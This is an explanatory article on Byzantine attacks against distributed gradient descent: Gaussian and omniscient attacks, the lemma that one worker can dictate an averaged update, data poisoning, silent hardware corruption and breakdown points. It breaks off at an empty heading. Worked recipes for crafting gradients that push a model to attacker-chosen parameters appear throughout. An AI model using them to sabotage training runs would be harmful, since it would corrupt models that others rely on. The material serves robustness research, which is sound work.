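# Gaussian and Omniscient Attacks on Distributed Gradient Descent

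## Background: training one model on many machines

The Gaussian attack and the omniscient attack are two ways to sabotage distributed gradient descent, the standard method for training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. In both attacks, some of the computers send false results to the machine that combines all the results. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) used both attacks in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* to test a defence they had designed. Other researchers soon used them to test their own defences.

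### Loss, gradient and step

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the loss low. The loss, which the designer chooses, is a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers in the training data.

Suppose a delivery firm wants to quote its customers a single delivery time of x minutes, using a model whose only parameter is x. If a delivery takes y minutes, the loss on it is ½(x − y)². The firm's deliveries take 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, so the average loss over all deliveries is ½(x − 30)² + 32. The 32 is half of 8 squared. It comes from the spread of the delivery times, and no choice of x removes it. At a starting guess of x = 40, the average loss is 82.

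The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter increases. Here it equals x − 30, which is 10 at the starting guess of 40. A positive gradient means that increasing x would increase the loss, so x should decrease. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate γ, from the parameter. With γ = 0.5, the first step moves x from 40 to 35 and the second moves it to 32.5. The steps shrink as x nears 30. A step that is too long can increase the loss even if it is in the right direction. In this example, any γ above 2 moves x past 30 and leaves it further away than before.

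Real models have many parameters, so the gradient is a vector, a list of the loss's rates of change with respect to each of the d parameters. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

Computing an exact gradient requires a pass through all the training data, which is far too slow to do at every step. According to figures in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 235,000 steps. Exact gradients would have required reading all the data about 235,000 times, so each step used a batch of 63 million tokens instead.

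That shortcut is stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient on only a random sample of the data, called a mini-batch. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many random draws equals the true gradient, g. A single estimate usually differs from g because a sample rarely has the same make-up as the full dataset. For example, one delivery picked at random gives a gradient of 40 − y, which has mean 10 and standard deviation 8. If that delivery took 50 minutes, the gradient would be −10 and would move x in the wrong direction.

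Larger batches reduce the random spread around g, but slowly. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of a mean of m independent examples is the variance of one example divided by m, so the standard deviation is divided by the square root of m. Averaging 16 deliveries lowers it from 8 to 2, and lowering it to 1 takes 64 deliveries in total. The spread that remains is called the honest noise, and s is its standard deviation for each parameter.

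### One synchronous round

The examples in a batch do not depend on one another, so many machines can share the work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, describe the usual arrangement. A parameter server holds the parameters and updates them, while n workers compute gradients, each on its own share of the data. Engineers call this data parallelism. Training proceeds in rounds:

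1. The server broadcasts the current parameters, x(t), to all the workers.
2. Each worker i draws a mini-batch, computes the gradient at x(t) and sends it to the server as a vector v_i.
3. The server combines the n vectors into one. The function that it uses for this is the aggregation rule.
4. The server multiplies the combined vector by γ, subtracts it from x(t) to get x(t+1), and starts the next round.

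The round is synchronous because the server waits for every worker's vector before updating anything. If a vector fails to arrive, the server in this setup uses a vector of zeros instead. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the server is reliable, and note that classical replication techniques could protect against its failure.

With averaging as the aggregation rule, the update is

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · (v_1 + … + v_n)/n.

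Now suppose the delivery firm has five workers, and each draws sixteen deliveries at random. The guess is still 40, and the true gradient is still 10.

| Worker | Mean delivery time in its batch | Gradient it sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 31.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 32.1 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 28.7 | 11.3 |

The five gradients sum to 51.5 and average 10.3. With γ = 0.5, the new guess is 40 − 5.15 = 34.85, close to the 35 that the exact gradient would have given, and the loss drops from 82 to about 43.8. The guess never settles at 30 because each round adds new noise. If γ stays at 0.5, x eventually fluctuates around 30 with a standard deviation of about half a minute. With one worker instead of five, the standard deviation would be about 1.2 minutes.

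### Why servers average

If each worker's vector is an unbiased estimate of g, their mean is too. Averaging also reduces the noise from s to s/√n, by the same square-root law that applies to mini-batches. In the example, the noise falls from 2 to about 0.9. Averaging the gradients from five batches of sixteen deliveries gives exactly the gradient that one machine would have computed on all eighty, so splitting the work does not reduce accuracy.

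Averaging also takes little computation. The server needs roughly n additions for each parameter, and it can keep a running total as the vectors come in. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) call averaging the default choice for systems without faulty or hostile workers, and they compare the running time of their own rules with it. An alternative that compares every worker's vector with every other needs time proportional to n² · d, which is a lot of computation when d is in the billions.

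Distributed gradient descent remains in wide use, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) calls it the "workhorse" of modern distributed learning. Its largest users are the companies that train frontier models in data centres, where identical chips traditionally stay in near-perfect synchronization (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). The arithmetic is the same, but these systems often have no separate server, so the chips add up the gradients among themselves and all apply the same update. Keeping distant chips synchronized takes a lot of bandwidth. In simulations of eight data centres by Douillard's team at Google DeepMind, ordinary data-parallel training needed 198 gigabits per second, while the team's own method, which lets groups of chips work longer between exchanges, needed 0.84.

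In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data and send only updates to a server. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, lists next-word prediction on phone keyboards and medical imaging across competing hospitals as uses. The training objective is usually an average over participants, weighted by how much data each has. The delivery example's assumption that gradients are unbiased holds less well here. A phone's data reflect its owner's habits, so its gradient may be a biased estimate of g even when the phone works correctly.

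Training over the internet is the form of distributed training most open to strangers. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the day, but that this amount was growing about twentyfold a year. *Agora* (2026) reports a run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model of 72 billion parameters with unvetted participants. Each participant took 30 training steps on its own and then sent the accumulated change in compressed form. The system scores these submissions, selects among them and rescales them so that no participant can dominate by sending a very large change, and then combines them with a plain mean.

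Such precautions make little sense unless a participant might send a wrong result. In a data centre with one owner, a wrong gradient most likely comes from a fault, but in an open training run it may well be deliberate.

### Byzantine workers

A Byzantine worker is one that may send any vector, through fault or malice. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described generals camped around an enemy city. The generals communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, but some are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". The generals represent the components of a computer system, and the traitors are those that fail by giving conflicting information to different parts of it.

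In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport recalls that the generals in the original title were Albanian. Albania was then a closed society, and few Albanians seemed likely to object. A colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians also lived elsewhere.

Lamport and colleagues required that all loyal generals settle on the same plan and that a small number of traitors not be able to make them adopt a bad one. When a sender has complete control over the content of a message, a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat, so the problem has a solution only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A parameter server removes that difficulty because every worker reports to one reliable machine, which makes the decision.

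The second requirement remains, and it is harder to meet for gradients. The generals are choosing between attack and retreat, so they can take a majority vote. The five workers in the delivery example all did their job and still sent five different numbers, so there is no majority. The server has to tell a false vector from a noisy vector sent by an honest worker, without knowing which workers to suspect.

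Blanchard and colleagues list software bugs, network delays, biases in local data and attackers trying to compromise the whole system as causes of such failures. They cover all of these by assuming the worst case, in which the Byzantine workers know everything about the system and cooperate. They proved that even one such worker can prevent averaging from ever producing a good model.

### Notation and the two attacks

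The symbols below recur throughout, with their values in the delivery example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of workers | 5 |
| f | number of Byzantine workers among them | 0 |
| d | number of parameters | 1 |
| x(t) | parameters at round t | 40 at the start |
| v_i | vector that worker i sends | 12.5 for worker 1 |
| g | true gradient | 10 at the start |
| γ | learning rate | 0.5 |
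| s | honest noise: standard deviation of an honest gradient, per parameter | 2 |
| σ | standard deviation of the random vectors in a Gaussian attack | none |
| κ | factor by which an omniscient attack enlarges the gradient | none |

Many papers, including those by Blanchard and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, write σ for the honest noise, which we call s. Our σ is a different quantity and differs enormously from s in size, so the distinction matters when reading the originals.

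When a model has many parameters, the noise in the separate coordinates adds up. The expected squared distance between an honest vector and g is d · s², so the typical distance is about √d · s. With 72 billion parameters, √d is roughly 268,000, so honest vectors can be far from g and from one another even when the noise in each coordinate is tiny.

In the Gaussian attack, the f Byzantine workers send random vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and a large standard deviation σ. Xie and colleagues point out that this requires no information from the other workers. In the omniscient attack, the Byzantine workers send an accurate estimate of g multiplied by −κ, where κ is large, so that the server takes a long step in the direction that raises the loss.

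## What the adversary may know and do

A threat model defines what an attacker can do and know, and what the defender can rely on. Blanchard and colleagues assume Byzantine workers that cooperate and know everything, including the aggregation rule and every other worker's vector. The defender can rely on at most f of the n workers being Byzantine, the server being reliable, and the honest workers drawing independent samples from the same data. The server does not know which workers are Byzantine. The Gaussian and omniscient attacks use only some of what this model allows.

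### What each assumption does

No defence works without a limit on f. If three of six workers send gradients near 10 and the other three send gradients near −10, the server cannot tell from the vectors which three to believe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, call an aggregation rule robust if the squared distance between its output and the honest workers' mean never exceeds a fixed multiple of the honest vectors' variance. They show that a robust rule can exist only if n is greater than 2f, and that the multiple is then at least f/(n − 2f). With 20 workers, this lower bound is 0.06 for one Byzantine worker, 0.75 for six and 4.5 for nine.

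A Byzantine worker may send any list of d numbers, even one that no real data could produce. It may also send nothing, in which case the server fills in zeros. This does little harm under averaging, since one silent worker out of five makes the step only about a fifth shorter. Filling in zeros requires synchronous rounds, because without a deadline the server could not tell a silent worker from a slow one and might wait forever.

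Collusion defeats some defences that would stop a single attacker. One such defence has the server pick the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. A lone Byzantine worker can get its vector picked only by sending something close to the honest vectors, which does little damage. Two Byzantine workers can get a harmful vector picked. If workers 1 to 3 in the delivery example honestly send 12.5, 9.0 and 10.8, and worker 4 sends −1,000, worker 5 can send −241.9, the mean of all five numbers including its own. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks −241.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the firm's quoted delivery time jumps from 40 minutes to 161.

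If the server knew which workers were Byzantine, it could ignore them and average the rest. But it can't reliably identify them from their past behavior. Xie and colleagues allow the set of Byzantine workers to change between rounds. In *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, a patent application that covers the 2017 experiments, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) point out that Byzantine workers can fool a fraud detector by behaving correctly at first.

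A Byzantine server could overwrite the parameters, and no aggregation rule would help. Replication works for the server because its calculation is small enough for several machines to repeat. Blanchard and colleagues explain that it does not suit the workers, because if they all computed the gradient on the same data, each would do the whole job and there would be no point in having many of them. If they voted on a proposed update instead, they could not check that it came from real data. The patent application also describes an arrangement with no server, in which each worker sends its gradient to all the others and applies the aggregation rule itself.

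Real systems most easily break the last assumption, that honest workers sample the same data. Suppose one worker holds only the records of a rural depot, where deliveries take 50 minutes on average. When the model's guess is 40, this worker's honest gradient is around −10. A Byzantine worker that reversed the true gradient of 10 would send the same number. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, cite a proof that no rule can estimate the honest mean with less than a certain error, which increases as the workers' data differ more and as the model grows.

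### How much the adversary knows

The formal definition of Blanchard and colleagues lets the Byzantine vectors depend on the honest ones in any way. In effect, the attacker can wait until every honest worker has finished and then compute for as long as it likes. Most attackers know less. The table lists what an attacker can work out from each kind of knowledge when the guess is 40, the true gradient is 10, and only worker 5 is Byzantine.

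| What the attacker knows | What the attacker can work out | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random vectors | A number unrelated to 10 |
| One mini-batch of its own | An estimate of g with error s | 10, give or take 2 |
| The whole training set | g itself | 10 |
| The honest vectors of this round | Their mean, an estimate of g with error s/√(n − f) | 10.05, from 12.5, 9.0, 10.8 and 7.9 |
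| The honest vectors and the aggregation rule | The server's output for any vector the attacker might send | The exact new guess |

The Gaussian attack needs only the first row, plus the number of parameters in the model.

An attacker may know the whole training set or the honest vectors, and neither kind of knowledge includes the other. An attacker with all the data can compute g exactly, but because it does not know which samples the honest workers drew, it can predict the average of their vectors only approximately. That is still enough to send training in the wrong direction. An attacker who sees the honest vectors can steer the server to an exact point, although it knows g only to within s/√(n − f).

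Knowledge of the aggregation rule matters most when the server does not simply average the vectors it receives. An attacker who knows the rule can test many vectors against it privately and send the most damaging one. In both the Gaussian and omniscient attacks, the attacker instead sends the same kind of vector whatever the defence.

### Two meanings of "omniscient"

Blanchard and colleagues describe the omniscient workers in the 2017 experiments as having access to all the training data, "as if they breached into the other workers share of data". These workers compute g from the whole dataset without reading what the honest workers sent in that round, although the threat model would let them.

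Xie and colleagues call an attacker omniscient if it knows every honest vector, and their version of the attack starts from the sum of those vectors. Later authors mostly follow this usage. For example, *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) defines omniscient workers as having access to everything that the honest workers and the server exchange.

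A worker with neither kind of access can estimate g from its own data. Neither definition counts it as omniscient, but whether its attack is weaker depends on how much data it has. Early in training, with a guess of 40, one mini-batch of 16 deliveries gives an estimate of 10 with an error of about 2. The estimate almost certainly has the right sign, which determines the direction in which a reversed gradient pushes the model. At a guess of 31, the true gradient is only 1 and the error is still about 2. If the noise is normally distributed, the worker gets the sign wrong in about 31% of rounds, and in those rounds its reversed gradient helps training.

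The worker can avoid this by using more than one mini-batch. If its share holds 1,600 randomly chosen deliveries, an estimate from all of them has an error of 0.2. Even at a guess of 31, the worker would get the sign wrong less than once in a million rounds. So if the data are spread evenly among the workers, a large enough share works nearly as well as the whole training set, and the attacker does not need to break into anything. A worker that held only the rural depot's records would do worse, because more data from the same depot would not remove the bias.

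Bouaziz and colleagues tested such an attacker on an image classifier with ten classes. The attacker knew the model's parameters, as every worker does, but could not see the honest gradients, so it estimated them from a separate set of images of the same kind. It then sent vectors chosen to make the average point opposite to its estimate. The attacker supplied only 1% of the gradients, yet the classifier trained with averaging reached a best accuracy of 10.1%, no better than guessing, which shows that an attacker does not need full omniscience to defeat averaging.

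### Corruption of single coordinates

The received vectors can be arranged in a table with n rows, one per worker, and d columns, one per parameter. In the 2017 model, up to f whole rows may be false. Xie and colleagues proposed a more general model, in which up to f entries in each column may be false, in any rows.

Suppose there are five workers and five parameters, and each worker sends a vector with one number per parameter. The first worker's first number is false, the second worker's second number is false, and so on. Every vector then contains a false number, so all five workers are Byzantine in the original model. Any rule that picks one of the received vectors, as Krum does, must pick a corrupted one. A rule that treats each parameter separately still has four correct numbers out of five for each parameter.

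The general model suits errors in data sent between machines. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues divided the parameters among 20 servers and let an attacker interfere with one server. Each number that arrived there had a 0.05% chance of being multiplied by −10²⁰. For a model with a million parameters, that server would hold 50,000, so each worker's vector would contain about 25 false numbers, but any given column would usually contain none. The attacker needs no knowledge of the data or of other workers' gradients, which Xie and colleagues consider more realistic than omniscience.

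The Gaussian and omniscient attacks replace whole rows, so a defence that stops them may still fail when errors are scattered across all the workers.

### False data instead of false gradients

In data poisoning, a misbehaving worker follows the training procedure but uses corrupted data, so the vector it sends is always a real gradient computed on that data.

Suppose the firm rejects any record of a delivery that took more than 120 minutes. A poisoning worker can invent deliveries of exactly 120 minutes, and at a guess of 40 its gradient will be −80. With four honest workers the average becomes about −8, so the guess moves the wrong way. As the guess rises, the honest gradients grow and the false one shrinks until they balance at 48 minutes, which is a bad quote but a limited error. By contrast, a Byzantine worker can keep sending −1,000,000 whatever the guess is. If the firm accepted any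 delivery time at all, a poisoning worker could produce any gradient by inventing a suitable time, and the two threats would be the same for this one-parameter model.

Models with many parameters are harder to attack in this way. The images that Bouaziz and colleagues used consist of 3,072 numbers each, far fewer than the parameters of a typical neural network, so most vectors are not the gradient of any image. At each step, the attacker computed the false gradient it wanted to send, then adjusted the pixels of some images to bring their gradient as close to it as possible. Bouaziz and colleagues borrowed this technique from privacy attacks, which reconstruct private data from gradients.

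The results depended on which attack the poisoners imitated. With 1% poisoned images and plain averaging, imitating a subtler attack made training diverge in three runs out of four. Imitating the reversed gradient, the closest relative of the omniscient attack, slowed training slightly at most. The same attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance when sent directly as a gradient, so much of its force evidently comes from the attacker's ability to send vectors that no data could produce. Even these poisoners could make new images at every step, whereas most studies of data poisoning let the attacker corrupt the data only once.

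Boudou and colleagues compared the two threats theoretically. Earlier work had found that both do similar damage to a model's performance on its training data, but in experiments Byzantine workers repeatedly did more damage to its performance on new data. Boudou and colleagues studied this difference through stability, which measures how much the loss on any one example can change if a single honest training example is replaced. A stable training procedure gives a model that does about as well on new data as on its training data.

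They assumed a convex loss, which has a single valley as in the delivery example, and a very good aggregation rule. They proved that the loss of stability is exactly proportional to f/(n − f) under data poisoning, and at most proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)) under Byzantine attack. With 20 workers, the two expressions are 0.43 and 0.87 for six misbehaving workers, and 0.82 and 2.12 for nine. Both expressions omit constant factors, so how each one grows with f is more informative than the ratio between them. As f approaches half of n, the expression for poisoning approaches 1 and the one for Byzantine workers grows without limit.

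An upper limit on the harm Byzantine workers can do does not prove that they can reach it. An attack designed to do that much harm caused more instability in experiments than the best possible poisoning attack. The proposed explanation is that a poisoned gradient is still a gradient of the loss function and shares its smoothness, while an arbitrary vector may not.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a possible defence. They let a worker show that its vector is the gradient of a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. Such proofs would exclude both random vectors and reversed gradients, but would not stop a worker from committing to false data.

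### Faulty chips

The best-documented source of wrong gradients in large training runs is hardware. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip computes a wrong result without signaling an error. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first models of that name, estimated that such events would affect training every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives the total number of unexpected interruptions in that period as 419.

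*Gemini 2.5* (2025) later reported that Google's training system repeated about 0.25% of steps because of suspected corruption. Of these repeats, 6% confirmed a hardware fault, or about one step in 6,700. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists temperature changes and badly timed operations among the causes of silent corruption, and warns that it becomes more frequent and more damaging as training runs grow.

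These faults are usually much milder than either attack. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using software that made healthy machines agree exactly, so any difference came from the fault. The largest error was 5.1% of the length of the true gradient, and on eight machines the error never reached 1%. In the delivery example, the largest error would be about 0.5, well below the honest workers' noise of 2, so a server could not detect it by comparing the workers' vectors.

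Small errors can do harm. When Ma and colleagues trained new models on the faulty machines, the loss looked normal but the parameters drifted away from those on the healthy machine. When they adapted an existing language model to a set of reading-comprehension questions, the loss on one faulty machine rose suddenly near the end, and the final model answered none of the questions correctly, while the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Each faulty machine trained its model alone, so no honest workers diluted the errors.

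Faults are occasionally enormous. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of flipping one bit in a number stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. If the highest bit of the exponent changes from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of 2¹²⁸, so a gradient entry of 0.00001 becomes about 3 × 10³³. This resembles the enlargement in an omniscient attack, but it affects one coordinate and may have either sign, so the general model of Xie and colleagues describes it better. The visible size of a fault also doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does. When Xia and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into small language models, some large jumps in the loss faded, while certain errors with little immediate effect did the most lasting damage.

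Faulty chips are rare, and their errors are not coordinated or tailored to the aggregation rule. Meta found silent corruption on about one machine in a thousand, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, so a run on 2,000 machines would include about two. In the 2017 experiments, 33% or 45% of the workers were Byzantine. Accidental faults also have simpler remedies. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that repeating the latest training step whenever an update looks harmful works well against them, but a malicious worker could send the same false vector again.

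### Strangers in open training

Large numbers of Byzantine workers are more plausible when strangers can join, as in the *Agora* and *Covenant-72B* runs. In the threat model, f is the number of Byzantine workers, and one person may operate many of them under different names. That person can make them collude without recruiting anyone else, and the limit on f then depends on how hard it is to register another worker.

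Such a person may also get much of the knowledge that the threat model assumes. If the training data are public, every participant with enough computing power is omniscient in the 2017 sense. If participants post their updates where others can read them before the round closes, the last one to post is omniscient in the sense of Xie and colleagues. Data-centre operators can keep both the data and the updates private, but an open project usually has to publish a good deal so that strangers can take part.

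Hospitals and phone users in federated learning have partial knowledge. Each can base an attack on its own data but normally cannot see the others' data or updates. Falsifying records may be easier for them than modifying the training software, which makes data poisoning the more likely threat.

### Is the model too pessimistic?

Xie and colleagues object that information about other workers can be difficult to obtain and that the omniscient attack is hard to carry out in practice. Partly for this reason, they recommend the coordinate-wise median for most uses, even though it converged to a bad solution under the omniscient attack in their tests. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, report the broader objection that arbitrary gradients are an unrealistic threat when most workers are trustworthy machines.

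Farhadkhani and colleagues studied personalised federated learning, in which each participant gets its own model. They proved that if the system learns reliably from honest data, any attack that uses false gradients has a counterpart that uses only false data. An attacker who can only corrupt records may therefore be as dangerous as one who controls the messages. The proof does not extend to neural networks in general, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that poisoned data usually did less damage to them than the gradients it imitated.

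A more general reply is that a worst-case model also covers weaker adversaries. If a defence provably works for any f vectors, it works for those sent by a broken chip or a badly informed attacker, so nobody has to guess how much the attacker knows. This argument holds for proofs but not for experiments, because a test with the omniscient attack tries only one choice of vectors, and an attacker with less information might choose more effective ones.

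Worst-case protection can also be more than a system needs. An operator who can ensure that every vector is the true gradient of some dataset faces only data poisoning, for which Boudou and colleagues proved a better guarantee. An operator who owns all the machines can also repeat suspicious steps on other hardware. Both safeguards are hard to provide in a network of strangers, where the 2017 assumptions come closest to the actual risk.

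## Why one worker can dictate an average

A single Byzantine worker can make the average equal any vector, however many honest workers there are. Blanchard and colleagues proved this in Lemma 1 of their 2017 paper. The lemma covers every linear aggregation rule, meaning any rule that multiplies each worker's vector by a fixed non-zero weight and adds the results. Averaging is the case where every weight is 1/n.

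### The lemma and its proof

Write the rule as F = λ_1·v_1 + … + λ_n·v_n, where the λs are the weights. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be the vector that it wants the server to use. The worker sends

v_n = (U − λ_1·v_1 − … − λ_(n−1)·v_(n−1)) / λ_n.

When the server multiplies this vector by λ_n and adds the honest terms, those terms cancel and only U remains, which completes the proof.

To make the average of n vectors equal U, the attacking worker sends nU minus the sum of the honest vectors. Suppose four honest workers send 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the fifth worker wants an average of −3. The five numbers must add up to −15 and the honest ones add up to 4, so the fifth worker sends −19.

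A worker that controls the average also controls the model. The server computes x(t+1) = x(t) − γU, where U is the average, so the worker can set the parameters to any x* by making U = (x(t) − x*)/γ. In the delivery example, the guess is 40, γ is 0.5, and workers 1 to 4 send 12.5, 9.0, 10.8 and 7.9. To make the firm quote 100 minutes, worker 5 needs an average of −120, so it sends −640.2. It could do the same in the last round of a long run that had gone well until then.

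However many honest workers there are, one malicious worker can still dictate the average by sending a longer vector, which is no harder to send. To lower the average by 4, it sends a number 20 below the honest ones when there are five workers in total, and 4,000 below them when there are a thousand.

### A small step in the wrong direction

Xie and colleagues give a less extreme counterexample. Worker n sends −g minus the sum of the honest vectors, which makes the average −g/n, the value of U in Lemma 1. If g is 1 and the honest values are again 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the fifth worker sends −5 and the average is −0.2. The server then takes a step in the opposite direction to the correct one and a fifth as long.

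Xie and colleagues show that this prevents learning by using the inner product ⟨F, g⟩ of the server's output F and the true gradient g. To compute it, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results. It is positive if the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees and negative if the angle is greater. For F = −g/n, the inner product is −‖g‖²/n, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. This is negative whenever g is not zero.

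The descent lemma connects the inner product to the loss. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, proves it for any loss whose gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. If Q(x) is the loss at x, a step of −γF gives

Q(x(t+1)) ≤ Q(x(t)) − γ⟨F, g⟩ + ½Lγ²‖F‖².

The same assumption gives a lower limit on the new loss, which is the same as the upper limit except that the last term is subtracted. That term contains γ², so the inner product outweighs it when γ is small enough, and a negative inner product then guarantees that the loss rises. Gradients are noisy in practice, but *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives a version of the upper limit for the expected loss, using the expected inner product and the expected squared length of the step.

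In the delivery example, L is 1 and the upper limit is exact. With g = 10, the counterexample makes the average −2. The inner product is −20, which adds 10 to the loss, and the last term adds 0.5. The guess rises from 40 to 41 and the loss from 82 to 92.5. If worker 5 does this in every round, the distance from the best guess grows by 10% each time. After ten rounds, the firm quotes about 56 minutes.

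A step can raise the loss despite a positive inner product if it is too long. An average of 50 has the right sign, but it would move the guess from 40 to 15 and raise the loss to 144.5. Blanchard and colleagues therefore require that a resilient rule's expected output have an inner product with g of at least a fixed positive fraction of ‖g‖², and that the output's typical size stay within limits set by the honest vectors.

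A rule can also fail the inner-product test even though its output is always close to g. *Fall of Empires* (2019) bases its attacks on this failure. Suppose a rule guarantees an output within 1.5 of the true gradient g. When g is 10, the output is at least 8.5 and the guess moves the right way. When g is 1, the output could be −0.5, which would move the guess the wrong way. The guarantee is therefore least useful near the end of training, when gradients are small.

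### What the proof needs

Lemma 1 assumes that the rule is linear, that the worker knows the honest vectors, and that it may send a vector of any length.

Knowing the honest vectors matters least. Suppose again that worker 5 wants the firm to quote 100 minutes. It knows n, γ and the current guess but not the honest vectors, so it subtracts its best estimate of their sum from 5 × (−120).

| What worker 5 knows about the gradients | What it sends | Average | New guess |
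|---|---|---|---|
| All four honest vectors | −640.2 | −120 | 100 |
| The true gradient, 10 | −640 | −119.96 | 99.98 |
| Its own mini-batch gradient, 11.3 | −645.2 | −121 | 100.5 |
| Nothing | −600 | −111.96 | 95.98 |

A worker that can't see the honest vectors can't set the average exactly, but it can come close if it knows g. The standard deviation of its error in the average is then s·√(n−1)/n, or 0.8 here. Even a worker that knows nothing about the gradients, as in the Gaussian attack, can move the average arbitrarily far by sending a large enough number.

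An average with unequal weights is also linear. Suppose the server gives the five workers weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the first four send honest values of 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the fifth must send −39.2 instead of −19 to make the average −3. A lower weight forces it to send a number of larger magnitude but does not reduce its control. As Blanchard and colleagues note, a weight of zero would remove it, but the server does not know which worker to exclude.

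A non-linear rule can remove the attacker's control. If the server takes the median of the five numbers in the delivery example, the result stays between 9.0 and 10.8 whatever worker 5 sends. Non-linearity alone is not enough, because taking the largest received number is also non-linear, and one worker can make that number arbitrarily large.

The remaining premise is that a false vector can have any length. Number formats do set a limit, but for 32-bit floating-point numbers it is about 3 × 10³⁸, far too large to protect the average. A tighter limit does help. If no false vector can be further than A from g, f Byzantine workers can shift the average by at most fA/n.

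Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied a threat with such a limit. Their misbehaving workers compute gradients correctly but on wrongly labelled data. They proved that, for a standard type of classifier, wrong labels can move a gradient only by a limited amount. They also proved that under averaging, the squared length of the true gradient falls to order (fA/n)² after enough training. This is why the worker that invents deliveries of 120 minutes could raise the guess only to 48. Its gradient is always 90 below the true one, and the true gradient at 48 is 18, a fifth of that.

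In experiments by Peng and colleagues, one of ten workers had wrong labels. When each worker's data came from a single class of images, averaging was more accurate than every robust rule they tried, although no rule matched training without an attack. A robust rule tends to discount unusual vectors, and when workers' data differ this much, the honest workers' vectors are all unusual. When the researchers instead divided the data evenly at random and trained their simplest model, averaging was noticeably worse than the robust rules. Averaging is a reasonable choice against false labels when workers' data differ greatly. This result does not extend to workers that can send any vector, unless the server limits those vectors, for example by clipping.

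### The breakdown point

Statisticians had studied the weakness of the mean long before distributed training. Their usual measure is the breakdown point, which Frank Hampel introduced in his 1968 dissertation. David Donoho and Peter Huber later gave a simpler version for finite samples. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, defines the breakdown point as the largest fraction of the values that someone can replace with arbitrary numbers while the result stays bounded.

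The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because sending a single value to infinity also sends the mean to infinity. The largest and smallest values also have a breakdown point of zero. The second-smallest of five values stays bounded after one replacement, and the median stays bounded after two, so its breakdown point is 2/5. For an odd number n, the median's breakdown point is 1/2 − 1/(2n), which approaches one half as n grows.

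Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, define the breakdown point slightly differently, as the smallest fraction of bad values that can cause a breakdown. By that definition the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n instead of zero. Under either definition, one bad value is enough to cause a breakdown.

The MIT notes prove that the breakdown point is below one half for any statistic that rises by c when every value rises by c. As with the limit on f, the reason is that when half the values are false, it is impossible to tell from the values alone which half that is.

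As Davies and Gather point out, a statistic without that property can easily have a breakdown point of 1. For example, a server could average the vectors and then cap the result at −20 and 20. This capped average has a breakdown point of 1 because no attacker could push it to infinity. But it fails the inner-product test, because worker 5 in the delivery example could hold it at −20 and raise the firm's quote by 10 minutes in every round.

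A finite output is therefore too weak a requirement for training. Bareilles and colleagues use a stricter definition of robustness, which limits the error to a multiple of the honest vectors' spread. The capped average fails this requirement too, because the attacker can cause an error of 20 or more even when the honest vectors lie very close together.

### An experiment from 2021

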